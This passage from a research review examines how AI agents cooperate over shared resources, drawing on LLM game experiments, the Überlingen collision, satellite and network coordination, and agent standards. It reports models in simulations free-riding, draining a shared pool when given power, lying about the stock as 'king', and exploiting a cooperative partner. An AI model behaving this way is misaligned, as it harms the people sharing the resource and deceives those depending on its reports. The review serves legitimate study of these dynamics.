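| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | Low contributors |

Punishment slightly lowered the models' contributions at every size. In an earlier experiment with people, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. The results differ partly because people's contributions collapse without punishment, while the models' did not. But most of the models still had plenty of room to contribute more, and they contributed less with punishment than without it.

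Revenge doesn't explain whom the models punished. How much punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it gave out in the next. The 1.5B and 14B models punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had received a penalty. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

Teo warns that the pattern of who was punished was unstable and needs to be replicated. The software also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read a model's answer, so the models may have punished more than the figures show. In addition, these models hardly changed their play from round to round in any version of the game, and a penalty can't change the behavior of an agent that doesn't respond to earlier rounds.

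Other models choose rewards over penalties. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents chose before each of 15 rounds between a public goods game with sanctions and one without. In the game with sanctions, an agent could spend one token either to give another member one token or to take three away.

Llama 3.3 70B chose the game with sanctions 99.6% of the time and contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens. People in the experiment this one was based on contributed 18.3. But those people imposed 1.66 punishments for every reward, while Llama imposed 0.06 and no model imposed more than 0.88. Rewards leave the group with more tokens than punishments do, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while each punishment destroys four. However, a group has to keep giving rewards for as long as it wants good behaviour,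 while a credible threat uses no tokens when everyone complies.

The reasoning models in this experiment, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and avoided the version of the game that had sanctions 72% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggested that stronger reasoning might lead models to free-ride.

A later and broader comparison, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), did not find this. It tested 41 open-weight models in six games, and on average the reasoning versions came about as close to the best outcome for the group as the others did. The original finding may therefore reflect OpenAI's early reasoning models more than reasoning itself.

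Kumar and colleagues also had their models play a commons game with and without sanctions. Ten agents in two groups of five drew on a pool of 100 tokens. Each token an agent took was worth 1 to that agent, and each token left in the pool was worth 0.3 to every agent. Each agent earned 10 if all ten took the maximum and 30 if none took anything.

Sanctions did not help here either. On a scale from 0 for the best group outcome to 1 for purely selfish play, the version with sanctions scored about 0.05 worse. Sanctions probably had little effect because agents could penalise only members of their own group. Governments face a similar limit, since each can fine only its own boats.

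None of these three experiments let agents talk, agree on a rule and then punish those who broke it. In Ostrom's principles, sanctions enforce rules that the users already have.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Punishment is only one way to make cooperation worthwhile. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four others in the same games with the same models. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, so the results don't depend on the models being inclined to help others.

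The prisoner's dilemma shows how each method works. In one version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

- With repetition, the same two players meet again and remember the last three rounds. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so a player that defects can expect its partner to defect later.
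- With reputation, players change partners every round but can see what a new partner did before. One version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- With a mediator, players can hand their move to a program whose plan everyone knows. The program might cooperate for both players if both hand over their moves, and defect for a player who hands over alone. Handing over is then never worse than playing directly. If the other player has also handed over, it earns 2, and defecting earns 1.
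- With a contract, players agree on payments in advance. Suppose a lone defector must pay the other player 2. The defector is then left with 1 and the cooperator gets 2, so cooperating pays more whatever the other player does.

The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, and then all the agents voted for any proposals they approved of. The winning proposal took effect, but players could still refuse to let the mediator move for them or to accept the contract.

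Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four methods can support full cooperation among rational players if repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputation includes the longer history. Universal defection also remains stable, however. In practice the methods differed widely. The table averages scores over four games, including a three-player public goods game, on a scale where 0 is a player's payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

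| Method | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation, short history | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, longer history | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
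| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Without any of these methods, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the others took advantage of it.

Contracts did best on average, partly because the two weakest models often failed to let a mediator move for them even when this was clearly in their interest. But contracts divided the gains unequally. Gemini without reasoning earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, because other players paid it. Claude was sometimes too generous and earned about half as much, though its score varied widely between games. A ministry whose system signs contracts would want to check who pays whom.

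Reputation worked surprisingly badly, and extra information about earlier partners made it work even less well. The models' explanations for their choices often cited uncertainty about the other player's intentions. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. A system may therefore gain little from a good record if its neighbours' systems respond in the same way.

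The researchers also simulated users who gradually switch to whichever models earn most. The average score fell to 0.02 with no method in place, but rose to between 0.99 and 1 with repetition, mediators or contracts. In the commons game that Willis and colleagues studied, by contrast, copying successful users led to heavy overuse in large groups. That game had no mediators or contracts, so the two results are compatible. Competition between models seems to favor whatever behavior the rules make profitable.

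These results assume guaranteed compliance, which states lack. The mediator always followed its published plan, and contract payments were automatic. The agents also knew everyone's payoffs and had no conflicting norms to defend. A fisheries contract between states would have to work even if a government refused to pay.

### When one user can take what the others leave

People who share a real commons rarely have equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four AI agents an advantage, following an experiment that Ostrom and two colleagues had run with people. The agents shared a pool of 120 dollars for up to 12 rounds. The money they left in the pool doubled, up to a total of 120 dollars, but the pool collapsed if less than 12 dollars remained.

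In the first version all four moved at once, and each could take up to 30 dollars. In the second, a "boss" with the same limit moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. In the third, a "king" moved last with no limit. In the fourth, the king also told the others how much was in the pool and could lie about it.

The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models:

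| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, the share of runs that lasted fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. The boss had the same limit as everyone else, so some of the harm came just from the boss moving last.

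The kings usually reduced their own earnings too. An agent earned a third of a dollar for each dollar it took and a quarter of a dollar for each dollar left in the pool at the end of the round. Suppose the other three agents take 45 dollars and leave 75. The king earns 25 dollars if it takes all of it and 18.75 if it takes nothing. If it empties the pool in the first round, it gains 6.25 dollars but loses the income from eleven more rounds.

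Pools collapsed even when the models understood the rules. In a separate test GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, yet its pools collapsed within a round or two under a king. In another test o4-mini detected every false report about the pool, but none of its pools lasted when the king could lie. The other agents could not act on what they knew because they could neither talk nor impose sanctions. All four agents in each run were copies of one model and, unlike real neighbours, could not threaten, bargain or form alliances.

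A state with a fleet large enough to take whatever its neighbours leave would be in the king's position if it could see their catches first. If it also ran the only survey of the stock, it would be in the position of the king who can lie. Two of Ostrom's principles address this, but only if the powerful state accepts both. Monitors who answer to all the users make false reports harder, and a limit that binds everyone removes the king's privilege.

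### Agents that can be copied, updated or replaced

Ostrom's principles assume that users stay the same from year to year and can't multiply at will. AI agents break both assumptions. Suppose a treaty divides the lake's 50 tons equally among registered agents, and each of five ministries has one. If one ministry registers a second copy of its agent, each agent's share falls from 10 tons to 8.33, but that ministry gets 16.67. It would also get two votes on any proposal. Shares and votes therefore have to belong to principals, in this case the ministries, however many agents each one runs.

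Updates make reciprocity harder to sustain. A neighbour's system may have kept to its quota for three years, but a new version might have replaced it last night. The old version's good record is weak evidence about the new one, and a ministry could escape a bad record by renaming its system. Neighbours therefore need notice of each update and a new cross-play test. The record of offences has to stay with the ministry, because otherwise graduated sanctions would restart at the lowest level after every update.

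A penalty aimed at an agent has a similar weakness. Teo's models barely responded to punishment, and a penalty can't deter a system that a ministry is about to replace. If the penalty instead reduces the fleet's quota, the ministry bears the loss and can retrain or replace the system in response.

The division of work between systems and principals would probably look like this:

| Principle | What AI systems could do | What their principals must agree first |
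|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Check every catch against a register | Who may fish, and where |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Recalculate the sustainable catch each month | Which survey to use and how much risk to accept |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | Apply a formula for shares | The formula |
| Participation in rule-making | Draft and compare proposals | Whether an approved proposal binds them |
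| Monitoring | Compare catch reports with landings and stock surveys | Access to one another's data, and who runs the monitor |
| Graduated sanctions | Apply a published scale | The scale, and who bears the penalty |
| Dispute settlement | Find errors in definitions and arithmetic | Who decides if they still disagree |
| Right to organise | Keep within the authority they have | How far a system may commit its government |
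| Nested layers | Divide a national quota among boats | The total and the national shares |

Of the principles that sustain a commons among people, monitoring carries over best to AI agents. Monitors who answer to the users had the strongest support of any principle in the 77 cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed, and software can check far more catches than a guard can. AI systems are also well suited to adjusting the catch to the stock, once their principals have chosen the rule. Proportional benefits are the hardest principle to carry over, because the parties may disagree about what the shares should be proportional to.

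Mediators and contracts could help once governments accept them. Five ministries sharing a lake could let a common program set all their catches, with a published plan for what it does if one of them withdraws. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can punish a player who stays out by defecting on the other player's behalf, but a program that answers one fleet's overfishing with more fishing would empty the lake sooner. It would do better to hold the other catches steady for a month and impose a different penalty, such as taking a deposit that each ministry had paid in advance.

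## Automated systems that already share airspace, orbits and networks

Automated systems that belong to different countries and companies already share airspace, orbits and network links. Their rules are much simpler than a government's idea of a fair share of fish, but they still conflict, and investigators and engineers have recorded the results. By contrast, most evidence about AI systems on a commons comes from simulations.

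### How two aircraft agree on a direction

Controllers on the ground normally keep aircraft apart. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which international rules call ACAS, is an onboard backup that works without help from the ground.

A TCAS unit queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft to track their distance and altitude. It calculates the time until another aircraft is closest by dividing the distance between them by the speed at which the gap is closing. Two airliners 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 50 seconds. Above 20,000 feet, the unit issues a traffic advisory when about 48 seconds remain, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. If the two are still going to pass too close when 35 seconds remain, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

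If both aircraft have TCAS, the units must not send them the same way. The US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, describes the procedure in a booklet on the system:

- The first unit to detect a threat chooses up or down, based on the positions and movements of the two aircraft.
- It sends the other unit a message that limits it to the opposite direction, and repeats the message every second.
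- The other unit normally receives this message before it makes its own choice, and picks the direction still open to it.
- If both units choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the one whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice.

An arbitrary tie-break, such as an identification number, is good enough for deciding which aircraft climbs, because neither crew loses much by going up instead of down. An arbitrary rule is also good enough for deciding which side of the road cars drive on.

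Safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few. These estimates assume that pilots begin the manoeuvre TCAS advises within five seconds and don't manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 was flying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles, and the same controller in Zurich was responsible for them.

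Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS unit. Their findings appear in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both TCAS units issue a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
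| 36 | The Tupolev crew starts the descent. Its TCAS issues "climb", and the Boeing's issues "descend" |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" advisory, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | The Boeing's TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
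| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS issues "increase climb" |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and was busy with a third aircraft that was about to land. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines, so a German controller who saw the danger could not get through. The instruction to descend came at least a minute too late to keep the required separation.

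Even so, the late instruction could have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of impact, so it would have passed that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. But the Boeing was descending too, because its crew was following TCAS. The controller didn't know this because TCAS had no active link sending its advisories to the ground, and the Boeing crew could not report their advisory by radio until 23 seconds after receiving it.

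The TCAS units worked as designed. Both aircraft carried the same model, BFU found no evidence of a malfunction, and the two units issued opposite advisories. The units received each other's messages and interpreted them in the same way, so the first two layers of interoperability worked. The third layer failed because the crews followed different rules when an advisory conflicted with a controller's instruction.

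### Four rules for one encounter

The two crews had at least four possible rules for avoiding each other:

| Rule | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's instructions | Descend to 35,000 feet | Stay at 36,000 feet |
| TCAS | Climb | Descend |
| International right of way | Hold heading and speed | Give way |
| Russian right of way | Descend | Climb |

Any of these rules can separate two aircraft if both crews follow it in time. The right-of-way rules also require the crews to see each other early enough, which the darkness and closing speed made impossible that night. The collision happened because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

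Under the Russian rule, a pilot who sees another aircraft at the same height on the left descends, and one who sees it on the right climbs. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so the rule called for a descent, which matched the controller's instruction and contradicted the TCAS advisory. The rule may have made a descent seem natural, but the BFU did not list it among the possible reasons for the captain's decision. The reasons it listed were that the captain trusted controllers highly, had reservations about TCAS, or did not know that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite advisory, but it could not determine which of these applied.

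### What the manuals and training contained

The documents that should have settled the matter conflicted with one another, and some contained contradictions. Two of the documents came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation rules.

| Document | Relevant content |
|---|---|
| Boeing operator's manual | Start the manoeuvre immediately, and never go in the opposite direction |
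| Tupolev flight manual | A visual lookout and the controller's instructions matter most, and TCAS is an additional aid. Manoeuvres against an advisory are prohibited |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control. Follow an advisory without delay, even if it is inconsistent with the controller's clearance |
| ICAO operating procedures | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority to use their best judgement |
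| ICAO training guidance of 1997 | If an advisory conflicts with a controller's instruction, follow the advisory |

The Tupolev manual also contained conflicting rules. Once the controller had ordered a descent and TCAS had issued an instruction to climb, the crew could not obey the controller without making a manoeuvre the manual prohibited.

The word "backup" also caused trouble, because it can mean either a last resort that overrides the controller or a substitute for use when there is no controller. Another passage in the Tupolev manual supported the second meaning by describing TCAS as an aid when the crew had no link with air traffic control.

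FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* sharply contrasts the airlines, with one training its crews to put the controller first and the other to put TCAS first. The German report is less clear-cut. It notes the ban in the Tupolev manual, but BFU also assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. The order of the two instructions may therefore have mattered as much as the airline's general philosophy.

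Neither crew had practised responding to a TCAS advisory that contradicted a controller. The Tupolev pilots' course had 40 hours of theory and eight of practice on board an aircraft, but no simulator sessions. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and the Tupolev's captain had made only four flights abroad with it in the first half of 2002. The Boeing pilots had trained in a simulator, but their exercises did not include such a conflict.

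A similar clash nearly caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier. According to the FAA, a controller confused two Japan Air Lines flights and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS then issued a "climb" advisory, but its crew kept descending, while the crew of the other aircraft, a DC-10, followed an advisory to descend. The crews saw each other in time, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. Both crews worked for the same airline, which suggests that unclear priorities explain the clash better than national differences do.

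### What the common rule fixed

Within two months of the Überlingen collision, ICAO's secretary general sent governments a letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), asking them to make sure that crews follow a resolution advisory even if a controller gives a conflicting instruction. The secretary general noted that the 1997 training guidance already recommended this. That correct advice was in an attachment about training, however, and the operating procedures still left the choice to the pilot.

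ICAO adopted stronger procedures in March 2003, and they took effect that November. In the United Kingdom, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now covers the Überlingen case by requiring pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

This rule gives TCAS priority over controllers only during a resolution advisory. Drozdowski's *ACAS Bulletin 22* explains that pilots must obey the controller until an advisory appears, and then follow the advisory. Once the danger has passed, they return to the controller's instructions. Controllers must not redirect an aircraft whose crew has reported an advisory.

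EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, described a case in which the rule worked. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 737 to climb immediately, but the aircraft's TCAS issued a "descend" instruction, while the TCAS on an approaching Airbus A320 issued a "climb" instruction. Both crews followed TCAS and passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart. The case began with much the same contradiction as Überlingen, though one case isn't enough to establish how often the rule succeeds.

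Some crews have since made the opposite mistake, giving TCAS priority before it had issued an instruction to follow. Drozdowski reports that pilots ignored controllers after receiving only a traffic advisory or just seeing another aircraft on the TCAS display.

The software also needed to cope better with pilots who did not follow its advisories. At the time of Überlingen, TCAS could already reverse an advisory during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at nearly the same altitude, so neither unit reversed its advisory. Version 7.1, published in 2008, detects this situation. Engineers designed it to coordinate with older versions because airlines could not replace every unit at once.

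Ignoring a coordinated advisory can be worse than having no TCAS. According to the training guidance attached to the ICAO letter, a crew that does not respond restricts the choices of the other aircraft's unit, which has ruled out the direction the first aircraft was expected to take. A false announcement on the lake could do similar harm, because a neighbour that relied on it might leave a smaller margin than it would have with no announcement.

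### Satellites that dodge in the same direction

Satellite operators predict close approaches from tracking data and decide for themselves whether to move. They have no worldwide equivalent of an air traffic controller, and no device that every satellite must carry to coordinate avoidance.

If two satellite operators don't share their plans, their sensible manoeuvres can cancel each other out. Suppose satellite P is due to pass 100 metres above satellite Q. P's operator raises P by 400 metres, expecting a gap of 500. Q's operator doesn't know this and also raises Q by 400 metres, expecting it to pass 300 metres above P. Both manoeuvres go as planned, and P still passes only 100 metres above Q. More accurate tracking beforehand would not have helped, because each operator was wrong about what the other would do next.

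Operators have had trouble exchanging this information. In September 2019, the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a satellite in SpaceX's Starlink internet constellation. The two organisations had been in contact, but SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing later messages about the rising risk.

In December 2021 China told the United Nations that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites. It said the satellite in the second case had been manoeuvring continuously, which made its path hard to predict. The United States replied that neither close approach had met its threshold for an emergency warning. The two governments differed over how much risk called for action, much as the mackerel parties did over how much risk to take with the stock.

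An agreement about which spacecraft moves can prevent both from manoeuvring at once. In 2021 NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites would move out of the way and that NASA's spacecraft would hold their course. This serves the same purpose as the tie-break in TCAS, except that moving uses fuel, and one side uses most of it. Both parties were American and already worked together. Rival governments might find it harder to agree on whose spacecraft should move.

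### How algorithms divide a network link

Computers that send data over the same internet link share its capacity. If they send more than the link can carry, the excess waits in a queue, and the link discards whatever the queue can't hold. Each computer runs a congestion-control algorithm that sets how fast it sends data.

CUBIC, a widely used algorithm, sends data faster until it detects losses, then cuts the amount in transit by 30%. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, estimates the link's speed and delay and uses those estimates to set how fast it sends. Its original version mostly did not slow down when data was lost. Connections that all use CUBIC, or all use BBR, can divide a link fairly evenly when their delays are similar.

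When the queue fills on a link shared by CUBIC and the original BBR, and the link discards data, CUBIC slows down but BBR largely does not. In 2019 Ranysha Ware and colleagues reported that a single BBR connection could take about 40% of a link's capacity against as many as 16 CUBIC connections. An equal split would give each of the 17 connections about 5.9%. If the 16 CUBIC connections share the remaining 60% equally, each gets 3.75%.

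This closely resembles the clash between Systems A and B, since each algorithm follows a reasonable rule and the problem appears only in cross-play. BBR's designers wanted high speeds without long queues, and they had good reason to distrust losses as a sign of congestion, because data can be lost on a link that isn't full. Google has since revised BBR to respond more to losses.

In its 2025 guidelines, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, asks designers to consider whether a new algorithm would do more harm to other traffic on a shared link than existing standard algorithms do. Harm includes added delay, lost data and an unequal share, though the IETF does not demand exactly equal shares. A comparable test for fishing systems would compare how much a ministry's new system reduces a neighbour's catch with how much the old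 one did.

Dividing a link equally among connections would not guarantee users equal shares. If one program opens three connections and another opens one, the first gets 75% of the link. A ministry could exploit the same loophole by registering extra copies of its agent to claim more fish.

### Where a fishery differs

All the pilots in these encounters wanted to avoid a collision, and none could gain by disobeying TCAS. The manoeuvre is brief, and afterwards both aircraft can return to their routes. Satellite operators have slightly more to disagree about, because someone has to use fuel. Network algorithms compete for real shares of a link, but sending too much data in one second does not reduce what the link can carry in the next, whereas overfishing reduces what the lake can yield later.

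Success is also easier to measure in these systems. TCAS's developers ran millions of simulated encounters and could count how many brought the aircraft too close together. Network engineers can measure speed, delay and losses. They may disagree about how to weigh these, but seldom because their deeper values differ. A and B cannot use a similar measurement to settle whether equal shares are fairer than shares based on past catches.

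The most useful idea to borrow may be a last-resort rule that temporarily overrides each side's normal instructions. Suppose A and B never settle their dispute and keep taking 25 and 35 tons, but their ministries agree that nobody fishes in a month that starts with less than 90 tons of fish in the lake. After a catch of 60 tons, the stock recovers only to 80, so both fleets skip a month and it recovers fully. They catch 60 tons every two months instead of the 100 they could have had, but the stock survives, and neither side has to accept the other's idea of fairness.

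The Überlingen collision suggests two precautions. Both ministries would need to state this rule's priority in the same words in their systems' instructions, and they should test the systems with a contradictory order from their own side, such as a demand to fill the quota during a closed month. Fishing also needs a safeguard that TCAS does not, because B could gain another 35 tons by fishing through the closed month while A caught nothing. The rule would therefore need monitoring and a penalty large enough to remove that gain.

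## How international technical standards are agreed, and what those for AI agents cover

A closed-month rule for the lake works only if every ministry gives its system the same text, so the ministries need a way to agree on the wording. Governments and companies have long agreed on shared texts through international standards bodies, on subjects such as freight containers and wireless networks. Several of these bodies are now working on AI agents, but mostly on messages and identity rather than on who gets how much of a shared resource.

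A standard is a written specification that people may choose to follow. It becomes binding only when a law adopts it (Büthe and Mattli, *Standards for global markets*, 2010). Laws often do, partly because members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to use international standards, whenever possible, as the basis for technical rules that affect market access.

### Everyone gains, but not equally

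Suppose two ministries report their catches in different formats. A common format would save each of them 10 units of money a year, but the ministry that adopts the other's format would spend 4 units a year on conversion.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's format | A 10, B 6 | A 0, B 0 |
| A uses B's format | A −4, B −4 | A 6, B 10 |

As in the concert game, both ministries gain by using the same format, but each prefers its own. Whichever moves first can decide which format they both use. If B has already installed its format and won't change, A does best to switch and get 6.

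B may also be able to get A to switch by making A lose more if it keeps its own format. Suppose conversion costs 12 units instead of 4. A would then lose 2 by switching, so it keeps its own format. But if B closes its ports to fish without paperwork in B's format, and this costs A 5, A will switch to avoid the larger loss. The ministries then have a common standard, but A is 2 units worse off than it was without one.

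In a 1991 article, *Global Communications and National Power*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that power was central to such disputes. States can use power to decide who takes part, who moves first and what the others gain or lose. Krasner argued that in global communications, states mostly disagreed about which of several efficient agreements to choose, rather than simply failing to find one.

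The outcome depended on whether a powerful state needed the others' consent. A country with satellites can photograph another country from orbit without asking, and states never agreed on common rules for this. Two transmitters on the same radio frequency can ruin each other's signals, so states created rules for sharing frequencies and changed them as the balance of power changed. A fish stock is more like the radio spectrum, since any large fleet can ruin it for the rest. The mackerel shares also came under pressure once Iceland had a large fleet in the fishery.

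Sometimes switching is so expensive that no standard emerges. Büthe and Mattli give the example of electrical plugs, which still differ even between countries with the same voltage. A common plug would help trade and make homes in some countries safer. But engineers have not found a safe design that fits the existing sockets of more than a few countries, so people would need hundreds of millions of adapters, and many countries would eventually have to replace every socket.

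### Why power is not the whole explanation

If power alone decided standards, American and European companies should do about equally well, because the United States and Europe have similar economic and political weight. Büthe and Mattli tested this in 2001 and 2002 with a survey that received 1,385 responses from companies in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

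Most companies expected international standard-setting to grow, 87% in the United States and 95% in Europe. But only 52% of the American companies thought that standards *should* be developed mainly at the international level, compared with 93% of the European ones. American companies also reported more often than European ones that the first draft of a new international standard differed from what they already did.

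Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap to domestic institutions. A European country usually has one national standards body, which passes on news of international proposals and works out a single national position. The United States has several hundred competing standards bodies, which treat information about international work as something to sell to their members. American companies therefore tend to hear about proposals later, and their delegates may contradict each other.

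Those who hear late are at a disadvantage because the early stages settle a standard's scope and basic principles. In the survey, companies rated involvement, especially early involvement, as the most important reason for their successes. These are manufacturers' own judgements from more than twenty years ago. Still, the survey undermines the idea that experts simply find the best technical answer. If they did, neither side would have a consistent advantage.

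A ministry could have the same trouble with a fisheries standard. If its navy, fishing agency and AI supplier each sent a delegate with a different position, a smaller neighbour with one clear position might do better.

### Who votes, and what consensus means

Büthe and Mattli estimate that two bodies produce about 80% of international product standards. They are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the IETF also publish standards. Each of these bodies has its own way of reaching a decision:

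| Body | Who does the work | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Experts, mostly from industry, whom national standards bodies send | National bodies, with one vote each | Usually 18 to 36 months |
| ITU | Governments, companies and research institutes | Governments have the last word on texts that affect policy | About two months for final approval of a technical text, after drafting that can take years |
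| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Senior engineers judge whether there is "rough consensus" | Often several years |

At ISO and IEC, a draft goes through five stages, from proposal to approval. Members settle more detail at each stage and can't reopen what they settled earlier unless they reject the draft. To pass the final vote, the draft needs the support of two-thirds of the countries that take an active part, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.

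ISO and IEC define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, which does not require everyone to agree. Büthe and Mattli report that an objection counts only if it comes with a technical reason. Members have overruled objections that lacked one. At the ITU, by contrast, a single government at the approval meeting can block a text that has policy or regulatory implications.

The IETF avoids formal votes and works by rough consensus, which means that a group has considered every serious objection, even if some people remain unhappy with the answer. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a July 2026 meeting in Vienna, where engineers discussed whether to start a working group on AI agent communication. In a show of hands, 154 people were for it and 51 against, but they also thought the proposed scope was wrong, by 124 to 38. The counts were not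 binding, and the chairs took the question back to a mailing list, where people who had not been in the room could object.

### How China's wireless standard lost

In 2003 China published a security standard for wireless networks, called WAPI, and planned to require it in all wireless equipment sold in the country. It was incompatible with the security in Wi-Fi, which laptop makers around the world were already using. WAPI also relied on a secret encryption method that the government shared with only a small group of Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them, possibly a competitor, to sell in China.

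Both sides would have gained from a single standard, because the same laptop could then be sold everywhere, but they disagreed about who should switch. China could threaten to close its market to foreign suppliers, who could in turn threaten to leave. Intel said it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China, and the US government objected to the requirement as a trade barrier. In April 2004 China agreed to postpone it indefinitely.

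China then proposed WAPI to ISO and IEC. The competing proposal was 802.11i, from the IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States. In a ballot that ended in March 2006, the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China accused the IEEE of unfair conduct and appealed without success. It proposed WAPI again in 2009 but withdrew the proposal two years later.

Krasner's argument fits the standoff of 2004, when each side threatened to penalize the other for refusing. The ballot fits Büthe and Mattli's account better. ISO and IEC had already adopted the IEEE's basic Wi-Fi standard, so China was trying to change a design others had written. It also kept the encryption method secret until January 2006, when the ballot was well under way, which left foreign experts little time to examine it. Manufacturers had meanwhile built a great many Wi-Fi devices. The case does not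 show which of these factors mattered most.

WAPI survived because China still controlled its own market. From about 2009, China approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, and manufacturers, including Apple, complied. A phone can support two security standards and use whichever the network requires, but two fleets sharing one catch can't each follow a different rule for dividing it.

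### Protocols for AI agents in late 2026

Companies have moved faster than the standards bodies. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent find another, give it a task and follow its progress. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, now houses both.

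There are many other protocols. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) describes a "land grab" that extends to payments and identity. But the protocols overlap less than one might expect from their number. *AI Agent Standards* (Green, 2026) finds that most of the well-known ones solve different problems. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds little direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web.

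The slower standards bodies have trouble keeping up. In Vienna, engineers proposed an IETF protocol for agent sessions, which would keep track of a long exchange even if someone paused it or a connection failed. Five days later, a new version of MCP dropped sessions. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls the new design stateless, meaning each request contains whatever the server needs to answer it. This makes it easier to spread work over many servers. The two designs may be compatible, since the IETF protocol would operate beneath MCP, but several people in Vienna asked why MCP's users would want it.

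The American government has left most of the work to industry. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme that supports industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and funds research on agent security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* also lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim.

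China has published a more complete national system. In June 2026 it released seven documents under the number GB/Z 185-2026. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), they cover the following:

- Overall architecture.
- Identity codes, which registration providers allocate centrally, one for each agent.
- Identity management, including accounts, credentials, suspension and revocation.
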